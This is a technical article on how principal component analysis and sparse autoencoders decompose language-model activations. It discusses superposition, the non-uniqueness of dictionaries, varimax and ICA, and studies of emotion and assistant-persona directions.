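# Principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders, and whether sparse dictionary elements count as interpretable features

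## Activations, bases and dictionaries

Principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both rewrite the internal activations of a neural network as weighted sums of learned directions. PCA is a standard statistical technique. An SAE is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, and is now one of the most widely used tools for studying what language models represent. Both methods can reconstruct the activations from their learned directions with little error. They differ in the restriction they place on the directions or on the weights, which largely determines what a learned direction can mean. Many researchers interpret an SAE's directions as the concepts a model uses. Accurate reconstruction is not enough to justify this interpretation, and researchers disagree about how much of it is correct.

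### Activation vectors and their coordinates

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token (a word or piece of a word) or each image. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, so each token gave them 512 numbers, or one point in a 512-dimensional space. They collected 8 billion such points.

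A direction is a vector of length one in this space. A basis is a set of directions whose weighted sums give every vector in exactly one way, and the weights are the vector's coordinates. A space of d dimensions needs exactly d directions for a basis. The neurons provide one basis, with one axis per neuron, but there are infinitely many others. If two neurons have activations 3 and 1, the coordinates in the neuron basis are (3, 1). Rotating both axes counterclockwise by 45° changes the same vector's coordinates to about (2.83, −1.41). The axes don't have to be at right angles. With the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the coordinates are (2.25, 1.25). In this basis, a coordinate no longer equals the vector's projection onto the corresponding direction. For (1, 0), the coordinate is 2.25 but the projection is 3. The direction used to add a quantity to a vector can therefore differ from the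 direction used to read it out.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that whether the neuron axes are special depends on the layer. Multiplying the vectors in which a language model stores its words by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by M⁻¹, gives an identical model with completely different axes, so there is no reason to expect any one of the original axes to mean anything in particular. Other layers apply an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each neuron separately. This breaks the symmetry, and the paper calls the neuron axes of such a layer a privileged basis. Asking whether a single neuron has a meaning makes sense only in these layers, and even there a neuron may not have one.

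### Why researchers look for other directions

In the model Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron often responded to several unrelated kinds of input. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. We can infer little about the input from knowing only that a polysemantic neuron is active, and explanations of the model in terms of its neurons become very hard to follow.

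Polysemantic neurons can arise in different ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the mildest case, in which a network stores two properties along perpendicular directions that happen to lie at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both properties, but rotating the axes separates the properties without loss. A network may also store more properties than it has neurons, in which case no basis can give each property its own axis.

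Bricken and colleagues found that the training objective can also make neurons polysemantic. They considered a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in one context only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two contexts, although nothing is stored in overlapping directions. Polysemantic neurons are thus a good reason to look at directions other than the neuron axes, but only weak evidence about what those directions represent.

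### The template that PCA and SAEs share

Both methods approximate each activation vector x by

x ≈ b + Dz = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is an offset, and D is a matrix whose columns d₁, …, dₘ are the dictionary's directions. Every vector x in the data shares b and D but has its own code z, which lists how much of each direction goes into x. Fitting minimizes the squared error ‖x − b − Dz‖², summed over the data, under some constraint on D or z.

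The constraint does nearly all the work. With as many directions as dimensions and no constraint, every basis gives zero error, the neuron axes included. The textbook *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) makes the same point about autoencoders, which are networks trained to output their own input: an unconstrained one just learns to copy. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the freedom in general form. For any invertible matrix B, one can replace D by DB and z by B⁻¹z, and the reconstruction does not change. Squared error alone cannot favour one of these dictionaries over another. A penalty on the size of each coefficient removes most of the freedom, leaving only reorderings of the directions and flips of sign. (It does not follow that only one dictionary fits the data well.)

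*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) used this template to unify several methods for finding concepts in image networks. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restated the template with a focus on SAEs.

| Method | Constraint | What a direction is |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | each code uses one direction, with weight 1 | the centre of a cluster of activations |
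| PCA | directions have length one and stand at right angles | a line along which the data vary most |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | no negative numbers in D or z | a part that can only be added |
| SAE | a small network computes z, with few non-zero entries | one of a few ingredients of a given activation |

PCA has an exact solution, whereas an SAE must be trained by gradient descent, usually with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. SAEs have the practical advantage of running on the same software and at the same scale as the networks under study. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) sensibly concludes that SAEs are one scalable form of dictionary learning among many, and that there is no special reason to treat them as the unit of analysis.

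### Two hypotheses about how networks store information

We can fit the template to any collection of vectors, including random ones. We can expect its directions to correspond to something in the model only if we make assumptions about the model. The usual assumptions are two hypotheses that writers often confuse with each other.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network represents features as directions, where a feature is, roughly, a property of the input such as "this text is a question". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give an exact version. Each feature i is a function that assigns a number zᵢ to every text, and each feature has a fixed vector aᵢ. The activation vector for a text is the sum of the vectors aᵢ, each multiplied by the value zᵢ for that text. The activation vector has to be linear in the values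 zᵢ, but the features themselves can be complicated functions of the input, and almost certainly are.

So whether the hypothesis holds depends on which features one considers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses a standard example, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear readouts trained to tell black stones from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, while those trained to tell "my" stones from "yours" reached 99%.

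Researchers have not settled on a wording for the linear representation hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes the claim that each feature has a one-dimensional direction from the claim that representations add and scale as their features do. In a 2024 post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith separated the strong claim that all features are linear from the weak claim that some are. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute the weak claim, because its defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the linear features. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data each time, which seems right, though it replaces the general hypothesis with many specific ones.

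Garg and colleagues also distinguish linear accessibility, the claim that a linear readout can recover each feature's value. As in the slanted basis above, the vector that reads a feature can differ from the vector that writes it. The reading vector must be nearly perpendicular to the writing vectors of the other features.

The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In Elhage and colleagues' formal test, the feature directions are the columns of a matrix W, and the representation is in superposition if WᵀW is not invertible, which is always the case when there are more features than dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Features in almost perpendicular directions interfere, since each active feature looks like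 a slight activation of its neighbours. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, there is little interference because they are seldom active together.

Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The readout for f₁ is h when h is positive and zero otherwise, and the readout for f₂ applies the same rule to −h. These readouts fail only when both features are present, because the features then cancel. They explain a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% when p is 0.05. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition so that overlapping directions count only if a single decoder can recover the features to a stated accuracy.

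A network could satisfy the linear representation hypothesis without superposition, for instance by representing 300 features as 300 perpendicular directions in a layer of 512 neurons. Superposition, as Elhage and colleagues define it, assumes linearity and adds the claim that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. An experiment that finds a direction for some property supports linearity but doesn't test this further claim. Neither hypothesis implies that people can understand the directions, which Smith called a logically independent assumption in the discussion under his post.

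The clearest evidence for superposition comes from networks small enough to inspect. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When all features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A large model would have enough dimensions to do the same. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k features are active at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features and read each of them linearly. But Elhage and colleagues chose the five features themselves, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's features. They also called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

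### Why an overcomplete dictionary is not a basis

If a layer has more features than dimensions, a dictionary that gives each feature its own direction must be overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on a layer of 512 neurons, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096. Papers often call such a set an "overcomplete basis", though it is not strictly a basis, because a vector has more than one set of coordinates in it.

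A vector can have many codes in the same dictionary. One example is a dictionary of three directions, w₁, w₂ and w₃, in a plane at 120° to one another, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues use. The three sum to zero, so adding the same amount of each to a code doesn't change the vector it rebuilds. The vector w₁ has the code (1, 0, 0), but also (2, 1, 1), (0, −1, −1) and infinitely many others. All of them rebuild w₁ perfectly, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them.

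Choosing a code requires an extra rule, such as taking the one with the fewest non-zero coefficients (the L0 measure of sparsity) or the smallest sum of their absolute values (L1). For w₁, both rules give (1, 0, 0). The sparsest code can also depend on whether coefficients may be negative. If they may, the sparsest code for −w₁, the vector that points exactly away from w₁, is (−1, 0, 0), which uses one direction. If they may not, as in an ordinary SAE, it is (0, 1, 1), which uses two. The vector alone therefore doesn't settle whether one thing is going on or two. No rule can distinguish equal activity in all three directions from no activity, because the three directions cancel.

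The hope that sparsity chooses correctly has good mathematical support. A classical theorem of compressed sensing, which Garg and colleagues restate, guarantees that for suitable dictionaries the L1 rule recovers every code with at most k non-zero entries, provided the number of dimensions is at least on the order of k log(m/k). The theorem assumes that the dictionary is known. With a trained network, researchers must learn the dictionary and the codes together from activations alone, without knowing whether sparse codes produced the activations.

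### Three uses of the word "feature"

Suppose someone reports that an SAE has found a model's Arabic-script feature. "Feature" could mean a property of the input, in this case that the text is in Arabic script. Garg and colleagues use the word this way, and for them features exist independently of any language model. It is hard to say which properties should count. Elhage and colleagues rejected "any function of the input" because a mixture of cat and car would then qualify as well as cat does. They also rejected "any concept people understand" because a model might discover a concept that people haven't. They settled, without much conviction, on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to.

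"Feature" can also mean a direction in activation space, for example the direction along which this model encodes Arabic script at this layer, if there is one. Any such direction would exist whether or not anyone had trained an SAE.

It can also mean an element of a dictionary learned in a particular training run. Bricken and colleagues examined one such element in detail, and even this hand-picked example did not quite coincide with Arabic script, the property it was meant to represent. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the element was active. The element was also inactive on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different element was active instead.

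Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also list neurons and circuit nodes among the things called features, and *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) applies the word to the activations themselves. From here on, a feature is a property that a model is thought to represent, and a latent is one hidden unit of an SAE together with its dictionary direction. Whether latents match features is then an empirical question, which the common usage tends to hide.

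Two questions follow. The first, a mathematical one, is how the choice of constraint changes the resulting directions, given the same activations and the same squared error. The second is whether the resulting dictionary describes the model or only summarises its activations. Elhage and colleagues could call sparse features in superposition the "ground truth" for their toy networks because they had built them in. Bricken and colleagues, who studied a real but tiny language model, asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of such elements or whether the elements are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did not take a side, but similar latents had appeared in a second model trained from a different random start, which inclined them to think the latents reflected something beyond the individual model.

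## Principal component analysis and the linear autoencoder

PCA selects directions by variance, a measure of how widely the data spread along a line. Write b for the mean of N activation vectors, so that x − b is the difference between one vector and the average. The covariance matrix of the data is

C = (1/N) Σ (x − b)(x − b)ᵀ

The coordinate of x along a unit vector u is uᵀ(x − b), and the variance of this coordinate over the data is uᵀCu. The first principal component is the u for which uᵀCu is largest. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to uᵀu = 1, gives

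Cu = λu

so u must be an eigenvector of C, a direction that the matrix stretches but doesn't turn. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ shows that the eigenvalue λ equals the variance along u. The first component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, which is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and so on through all the dimensions. The University of Edinburgh's *Autoencoders and Principal Components Analysis (PCA)*, a set of course notes, describes the covariance as an ellipsoid around the data. The components are the axes of this ellipsoid, longest first.

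### PCA as the best reconstruction

The same directions solve what looks like a different problem. Suppose we keep only k perpendicular unit directions, the columns of a matrix V, and rebuild each activation vector as b + VVᵀ(x − b). By Pythagoras, the squared length of x − b is the squared length of the part we keep plus the squared length of the part we lose. Averaged over the data, this means that

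total variance = variance kept + mean squared error

The total variance is fixed, so the k directions that keep the most variance also give the smallest error. These are the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues. The error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, and the fraction of variance explained is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them.

The Eckart–Young theorem of 1936 extends this result to directions that aren't perpendicular. Among all matrices of rank at most k, meaning that their columns lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the PCA reconstruction is the closest to the centred data in squared error. No other matrix is equally close if the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues differ. Changing the rule for computing the coefficients can't lower the error either, because any reconstruction from k fixed directions lies in the subspace they span, and the nearest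 point of that subspace is the ordinary projection. An SAE with k active latents can have a lower error than PCA with k components only because it can use different latents for different activation vectors.

However, minimizing the error with perpendicular directions determines only the subspace. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, points out that if V minimizes the error, so does VQ for any rotation Q, because the rotated directions are still perpendicular and span the same subspace. To get the principal components themselves, we must also require the first direction to be the best single direction, the first two to be the best pair, and so on.

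### What a linear autoencoder learns

A linear autoencoder is a network with one narrow hidden layer and no activation function. An encoder matrix E maps an activation vector x to k numbers, z = E(x − b), and a decoder matrix D maps these to the reconstruction b + Dz. Training minimizes ‖X − DEX‖², where the columns of X are the centred activation vectors.

The product DE has rank at most k, so by the Eckart–Young theorem the error can't fall below that of PCA. Setting D = V and E = Vᵀ reaches this minimum. Every optimal network therefore has DE = VVᵀ, the projection onto the subspace of the first k components. In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) credit Bourlard and Kamp (1988) with characterizing these minima, and Baldi and Hornik (1989) with extending the analysis to all points where the gradient is zero. If the eigenvalues are distinct,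 there is no worse local minimum where gradient descent could get stuck. The gradient is also zero at subspaces spanned by other sets of k components, but rotating any of these subspaces towards a component with a larger eigenvalue reduces the error.

Only the product of D and E is unique at the optimum. The freedom that Yao and colleagues described for dictionaries remains even in a perfectly trained network, because replacing D by DA and E by A⁻¹E, for any invertible k × k matrix A, leaves every output unchanged. As Plaut notes, the coordinates in the hidden layer are generally correlated and in no particular order. The solutions also aren't nested, so the first three units of a ten-unit autoencoder are not the solution for three units. Two training runs with different seeds can produce identical outputs with entirely different hidden units, so interpreting a single unit would be a mistake.

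### Recovering the axes

The simplest way to recover the principal axes is to train the autoencoder and then run PCA on its output. Researchers have also tried to find the axes in the weights. Plaut proposed using the left singular vectors of the decoder D, which are the perpendicular axes of the ellipsoid into which D maps a sphere of codes. This can't be right for a plain linear autoencoder, because D can equal VA for any invertible A, and a suitable A will align the ellipsoid with any perpendicular axes in the subspace. Plaut's paper now opens with a note that the proof of its main theorem contains an error.

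Yet Plaut's experiments had worked. Kunin and colleagues looked at the code and found the reason: training had used L2 regularization, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights. With this penalty, the loss becomes

mean squared error + μ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Most choices of A now change the loss, and only rotations and reflections leave it the same. Kunin and colleagues proved that E = Dᵀ wherever the gradient is zero, and that the left singular vectors of an optimal decoder are indeed the principal components. The network shrinks its reconstruction along component i by the factor 1 − μ/λᵢ, and drops the component altogether if λᵢ is below μ. Components with more variance shrink less, which also gives their order. But a single hidden unit may still be any rotated mixture of components, so a singular value decomposition remains necessary after training.

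*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) removes the remaining rotation by giving each hidden unit a penalty of a different strength. The loss is then lowest when the least penalized unit represents the component with the most variance, the next unit the second component, and so on. The paper proves that the only minima are the ordered principal components, up to sign, as long as the penalties are small enough to keep all k components.

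Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but then rotates the hidden units towards the components very slowly, along a narrow valley in the loss. The rotation gets slower as the number of hidden units grows, and it hardly shows in the training or validation loss. So even in this case, where the correct answer is known, a reconstruction error that has stopped improving is poor evidence that the hidden units have reached their final directions. Bao and colleagues sped up the rotation considerably by adding a term to the gradient.

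Another method, nested dropout, comes from Rippel and colleagues (2014). At each training step, one draws a number ℓ between 1 and k and reconstructs the data from the first ℓ hidden units only. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, write the loss as the average over ℓ of

‖X − DΛ_ℓZ‖²

where Z holds the codes and Λ_ℓ sets all but the first ℓ of their entries to zero. For each ℓ the error can't be lower than that of PCA with ℓ components, and the principal components reach all these minima at once. Any other optimal solution must do the same, so its first ℓ units must reproduce the projection onto the first ℓ components. Unit ℓ contributes the difference between the reconstruction with ℓ units and the one with ℓ − 1 units, which is exactly the part of the data along component ℓ. If the decoder's columns have length one, the result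 is PCA, in order. Bao and colleagues found that a version without the random draws also converges slowly when k is large. Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to SAEs, in the hope that different seeds will give more similar dictionaries.

### Two sources that PCA does not find

All these methods recover the principal components. Whether the principal components are what we want is a separate matter, and a small example shows how they can fail to be. Suppose a network has two sources, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and each activation vector is one of a₁, −a₁, a₂ and −a₂, with equal probability. The mean is zero, and the covariance matrix is

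C = ½(a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ) = [0.68 0.24; 0.24 0.32]

(with a semicolon between the rows). Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2. The components are the sum and the difference of the sources, scaled to length one:

u₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/‖a₁ + a₂‖ ≈ (0.89, 0.45)

u₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/‖a₁ − a₂‖ ≈ (0.45, −0.89)

Neither component lies along a source. The variance along each source is 0.68, so the first component falls between them, where the variance is 0.8. In the new coordinates, a₁ is about (0.89, 0.45) and a₂ is about (0.89, −0.45). Every activation vector therefore needs both components, although only one source is active at a time.

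The first component explains 80% of the variance, but if we keep only that component, a₁ and a₂ have the same reconstruction, (0.8, 0.4), and we can no longer tell which source was active. The information that distinguishes them is entirely in the second component, which explains the other 20% of the variance. A component with a small eigenvalue can therefore still be important to the network.

PCA only guarantees that the coordinates are uncorrelated, but in this example the principal coordinates are also statistically independent, because the four combinations of signs are equally likely. The activities of the sources are not independent, because whenever one is active the other is zero. Looking for independent coordinates would therefore lead to the principal components again. The sources differ from the components in giving each activation vector a code with a single non-zero entry, and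 neither the covariance nor the reconstruction error takes this into account.

A linear autoencoder with two hidden units could find the sources by luck. If the columns of D are a₁ and a₂ and the rows of E are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), it reconstructs the data perfectly and gives a₁ the code (1, 0). Infinitely many other networks also reconstruct the data perfectly. A weak L2 penalty disfavors the solution that finds the sources, because its squared weights add up to at least 5 however we rescale the two units, compared with 4 for two perpendicular directions of length one.

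### What follows from a component's properties

Principal components have three useful properties that hold exactly. Their coordinates are uncorrelated, so no linear formula can predict one from the others better than guessing its mean. For every k, the first k components give the best k-dimensional linear summary of the data. If the eigenvalues differ, the components are also unique up to sign, so two researchers with the same data will get the same axes, which SAE users cannot assume.

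But these are properties of a dataset and a procedure. PCA returns perpendicular directions whatever produced the data, as it did for two sources about 53° apart, so we can't learn how the network stores information from the fact that two components are perpendicular. PCA recovers both sources only if they are perpendicular and differ in variance. If a₁ and a₂ were perpendicular but equally common, both eigenvalues would be 0.5, and any other pair of perpendicular axes would be an equally valid result.

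The axes also depend on the data. In the example, u₁ lies about 27° from a₁. If a₁ and its negative make up 90% of the data instead of half, the angle shrinks to about 3°, even though the sources and the network are unchanged. The axes depend on units too. In the University of Edinburgh notes' example of data on people's height, weight and age, recording height in centimetres instead of metres makes the squared error of the same mistake 10,000 times larger and pulls the first component towards height. In a neural network, a few coordinates with very large values can also dominate the first component.

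Principal components are also less well determined when two eigenvalues are close but not equal. A small change in the data can then rotate the two corresponding components a long way within the plane they span, while the plane itself may hardly move.

### Reading components as emotions and personas

Several recent studies name the leading components of a model's activations after concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and identified the first component with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second with arousal (how agitated it is). Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on Google's Gemma 2 27B, an open model that had not been trained as an assistant.

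Claude wrote 205,200 short stories for the replication, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Hollowell ran them through Gemma and averaged the activation vectors at layer 31 of 46 for each emotion. Subtracting the overall mean left 171 vectors of 4,608 numbers each. Hollowell then removed directions in which activations vary a lot on emotionally neutral dialogues, and applied PCA. Because each data point is the average for one listed emotion, the components describe how those emotions differ from one another. They need not be important directions in the model's activations generally.

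The first component explained 26.7% of the variance. It ran from emotions such as "optimistic" and "kind" to "terrified" and "hysterical", and correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness for the 45 emotions that had them. The second explained 13.4% and correlated at 0.67 with ratings of arousal. The original study reported correlations of 0.81 and 0.66. On their own, these figures support both labels about equally well.

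Hollowell then tested whether each axis held up when the number of emotions or the layer changed. Only valence did, so Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated. With random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component about two-thirds of the time, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. This is unsurprising, since the third component explained 11.6% of the variance, nearly as much as the second. At layer 26, the second component's absolute correlation with arousal was only 0.41, but the best combination of the second and third components reached 0.71. The information about arousal was therefore mostly in the plane of those two components, but the PCA axes did not line up with it.

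Changing the stories has a similar effect. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each on its own stories and the other's. At the best layer, the correlation between the first component and valence was between 0.72 and 0.83 for all four combinations. The correlation between the second component and arousal never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's stories, but reached 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's. The same two models were tested on both sets of stories, so the stories must account for the difference.

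The label "valence" has more support. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), the first component correlated with valence at up to 0.89, while no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.90 with valence over 21 sets of vectors, though each set contained only six emotions.

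A correlation with human valence ratings doesn't establish that the first component is the model's concept of valence. A correlation of 0.72 means that the ratings account for about half of the variation in where emotions fall on the axis. In Gemma-4-E4B, van der Ben and colleagues also saw the correlation collapse around layer 18, while the emotion vectors kept much the same arrangement relative to one another.

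Part of the pattern may come from vocabulary. Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma's static embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed them, and the first component already correlated with valence at 0.48. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that averaged static word vectors reproduce much of the evidence that a model represents emotion concepts, even when the stories may not name the emotion, because this ban "removes the word but not the vocabulary that goes with it". The rise in the valence correlation from 0.48 to 0.72 suggests that Gemma's layers add something, and the arousal correlation rises much more, from 0.18 to 0.67. But we should roughly expect a first component that tracks valence in any representation that places words with similar uses close together.

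Hollowell's evidence is also purely observational, so it doesn't establish that changing an activation along the first component would change what Gemma writes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for personas in *The Assistant Axis*. They asked three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, collected 1,200 responses per role, and averaged the activations into 377 to 463 role vectors per model. The first component ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The roles' positions along it were highly correlated across models (above 0.92). The models' activations in their ordinary assistant mode lay almost at one end of this component, but well inside the range on the next nine.

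Lu and colleagues inferred that the first component roughly measures similarity to the default assistant. The study's design may have contributed to this result. A role could supply two vectors, one from responses in which the model fully played the part and one from responses in which it still called itself an AI. The data therefore varied in how much of the assistant remained, and PCA would probably capture that variation.

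For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues replaced the first component with a more direct measure, the average assistant activation minus the average activation for fully played roles. Pushing activations away from the assistant along this direction made the models more likely to adopt other identities. Pushing towards it made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful persona. This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that the first component is a unit of the model. The two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, which allows an angle of up to about 45° between them. The new direction was still found to be just as effective as the component, so many nearby directions would presumably work too.

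The more direct measure also depends on the data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the assistant direction computed from Chinese text had a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the one computed from English. Lu and colleagues still recommend the direct measure over PCA for work on other models, because the first component of another model's role vectors may be unrelated to the assistant.

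## What a sparsity constraint changes

PCA explained all the variance in the two-source example, but along the wrong axes. Choosing better axes requires a criterion other than variance. Psychologists looked for one decades before anyone did so for neural networks.

### Older criteria for choosing axes

Factor analysis summarises data such as exam answers by a few underlying factors. Suppose two factors fit many students' answers well. With one choice of axes, the first factor might look like linguistic ability and the second like mathematical ability. If we rotate the axes, each factor becomes a mixture of the two, and the fit stays the same. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) describes a long dispute over whether such factors can mean anything. Charles Spearman was among those who objected to rotating them. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin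 proved that if the factors follow a Gaussian distribution, every rotation fits equally well.

In 1935, Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that leaves the fewest non-zero entries. He called the result simple structure, and later complained that the idea had met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". Among other things, he required that every row of the factor table contain a zero and that, for any two columns, few rows be non-zero in both. If the data meet these requirements, most points in a plot of two factors lie along two lines through the origin, and the axes should follow those lines. If the points fill a disc evenly, the plot gives no good reason to prefer any particular axes.

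Thurstone rotated his factors by hand and by eye. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published varimax, which chooses the rotation by a formula. When the factor scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, varimax picks the rotation with the largest sum of fourth powers of the scores. A rotation can't change the sum of squares, so a large sum of fourth powers means a few large scores and many close to zero.

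Varimax finds the sources in the two-source data. We first whiten the data by dividing each principal coordinate by its standard deviation. This gives the source a₁ the coordinates (1, 1) and a₂ the coordinates (1, −1), so with their negatives the data are the four corners of a square. The fourth powers of each point's coordinates sum to 2. Rotating the axes by 45° puts the corners on them, √2 from the origin, and raises the sum to 4, its maximum. The new axes lie along the sources, which whitening has made perpendicular.

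Rohe and Zeng argue that sparsity makes factors easier to read and can also let the data determine their rotation. Maxwell proved that the Gaussian is the only distribution for which independent variables look the same after every rotation. If independent factors have any other distribution, the data contain information about their axes, although the covariance doesn't. Rohe and Zeng prove that PCA followed by varimax recovers such factors, up to order and sign, if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the Gaussian value. (Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance.) They also prove that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time meets this condition, unless it is always zero. By checking for zeros, Thurstone was therefore also checking whether the data could determine the rotation. Factors that are close to Gaussian need far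 more data. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sufficient sample size that grows as 1/(κ − 3)² as the kurtosis κ approaches 3.

Independent component analysis (ICA) develops the same idea. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes the procedure as centring and whitening the data, then rotating the axes until the coordinates are as non-Gaussian as possible. Non-Gaussian coordinates need not be sparse. In the two-source data, the principal coordinates have a kurtosis of 1 and the source coordinates 2. A version of ICA that looks for the kurtosis furthest from 3, the Gaussian value, would therefore return the principal components, which are independent here. Non-Gaussianity and sparsity favour the same axes when the sources are independent and rarely active. A source that is 1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise 0, has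 a kurtosis of 1/p, which is 20 if the source is active 5% of the time.

Liu and Han applied ICA to three language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The activations had much higher kurtosis along the directions of public SAEs than along random ones, although the SAEs weren't trained to maximize it. Kurtosis was higher still along ICA directions. In sparse probing, which tests how well a few coordinates can identify a concept, ICA was competitive with the SAEs and did better than PCA. This suggests that much of what an SAE finds is visible in the shape of the data, without a large dictionary. However, with a million activations, the standard ICA algorithm converged on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Scaling every activation vector to length one and accepting a fit once 95% of the components had converged raised this to 10.

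ICA can return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so it can't give every feature its own direction in a layer with superposition. Sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in 1996 and 1997 for small patches of photographs, removes this limit by allowing an overcomplete dictionary. It assumes only that each data point needs few of the dictionary's directions. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents sparse coding as a generalisation of ICA: if every source is unlikely to be active, most codes have few non-zero entries, and one can assume this sparsity directly.

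For a given dictionary D, sparse coding finds the code of x by minimizing

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the L1 norm of the code and λ sets how much sparsity matters. As Johnson and Corcoran (2013), in *Switched linear coding with rectified linear autoencoders*, point out, this requires a separate optimization for every input. An SAE trains a network to guess the answer in one step.

### Why sparsity selects the two sources

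Both dictionaries rebuild the two-source data exactly, but their codes differ:

| Dictionary | Code of a₁ | Code of a₂ | L0 per point | L1 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.89, −0.45) | 2 | 1.34 |
| Sources | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

No other pair of unit-length directions does as well as the sources on L1. To see why, write any exact code as x = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

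‖x‖ ≤ |z₁|‖d₁‖ + … + |zₘ|‖dₘ‖ = |z₁| + … + |zₘ|

All four data points have length one, so no code can have an L1 norm below 1. The code for a point x reaches 1 only if every direction it uses points exactly along x or directly away from it. To reach 1 on every point, a dictionary must therefore contain a₁ or −a₁, and a₂ or −a₂. If the dictionary has only two directions, they are the sources up to sign.

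Delisle and Tan (2026) prove the same inequality for non-negative codes in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. The directions must have unit length, because otherwise one could double every direction and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) normalised their dictionary directions for this reason in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

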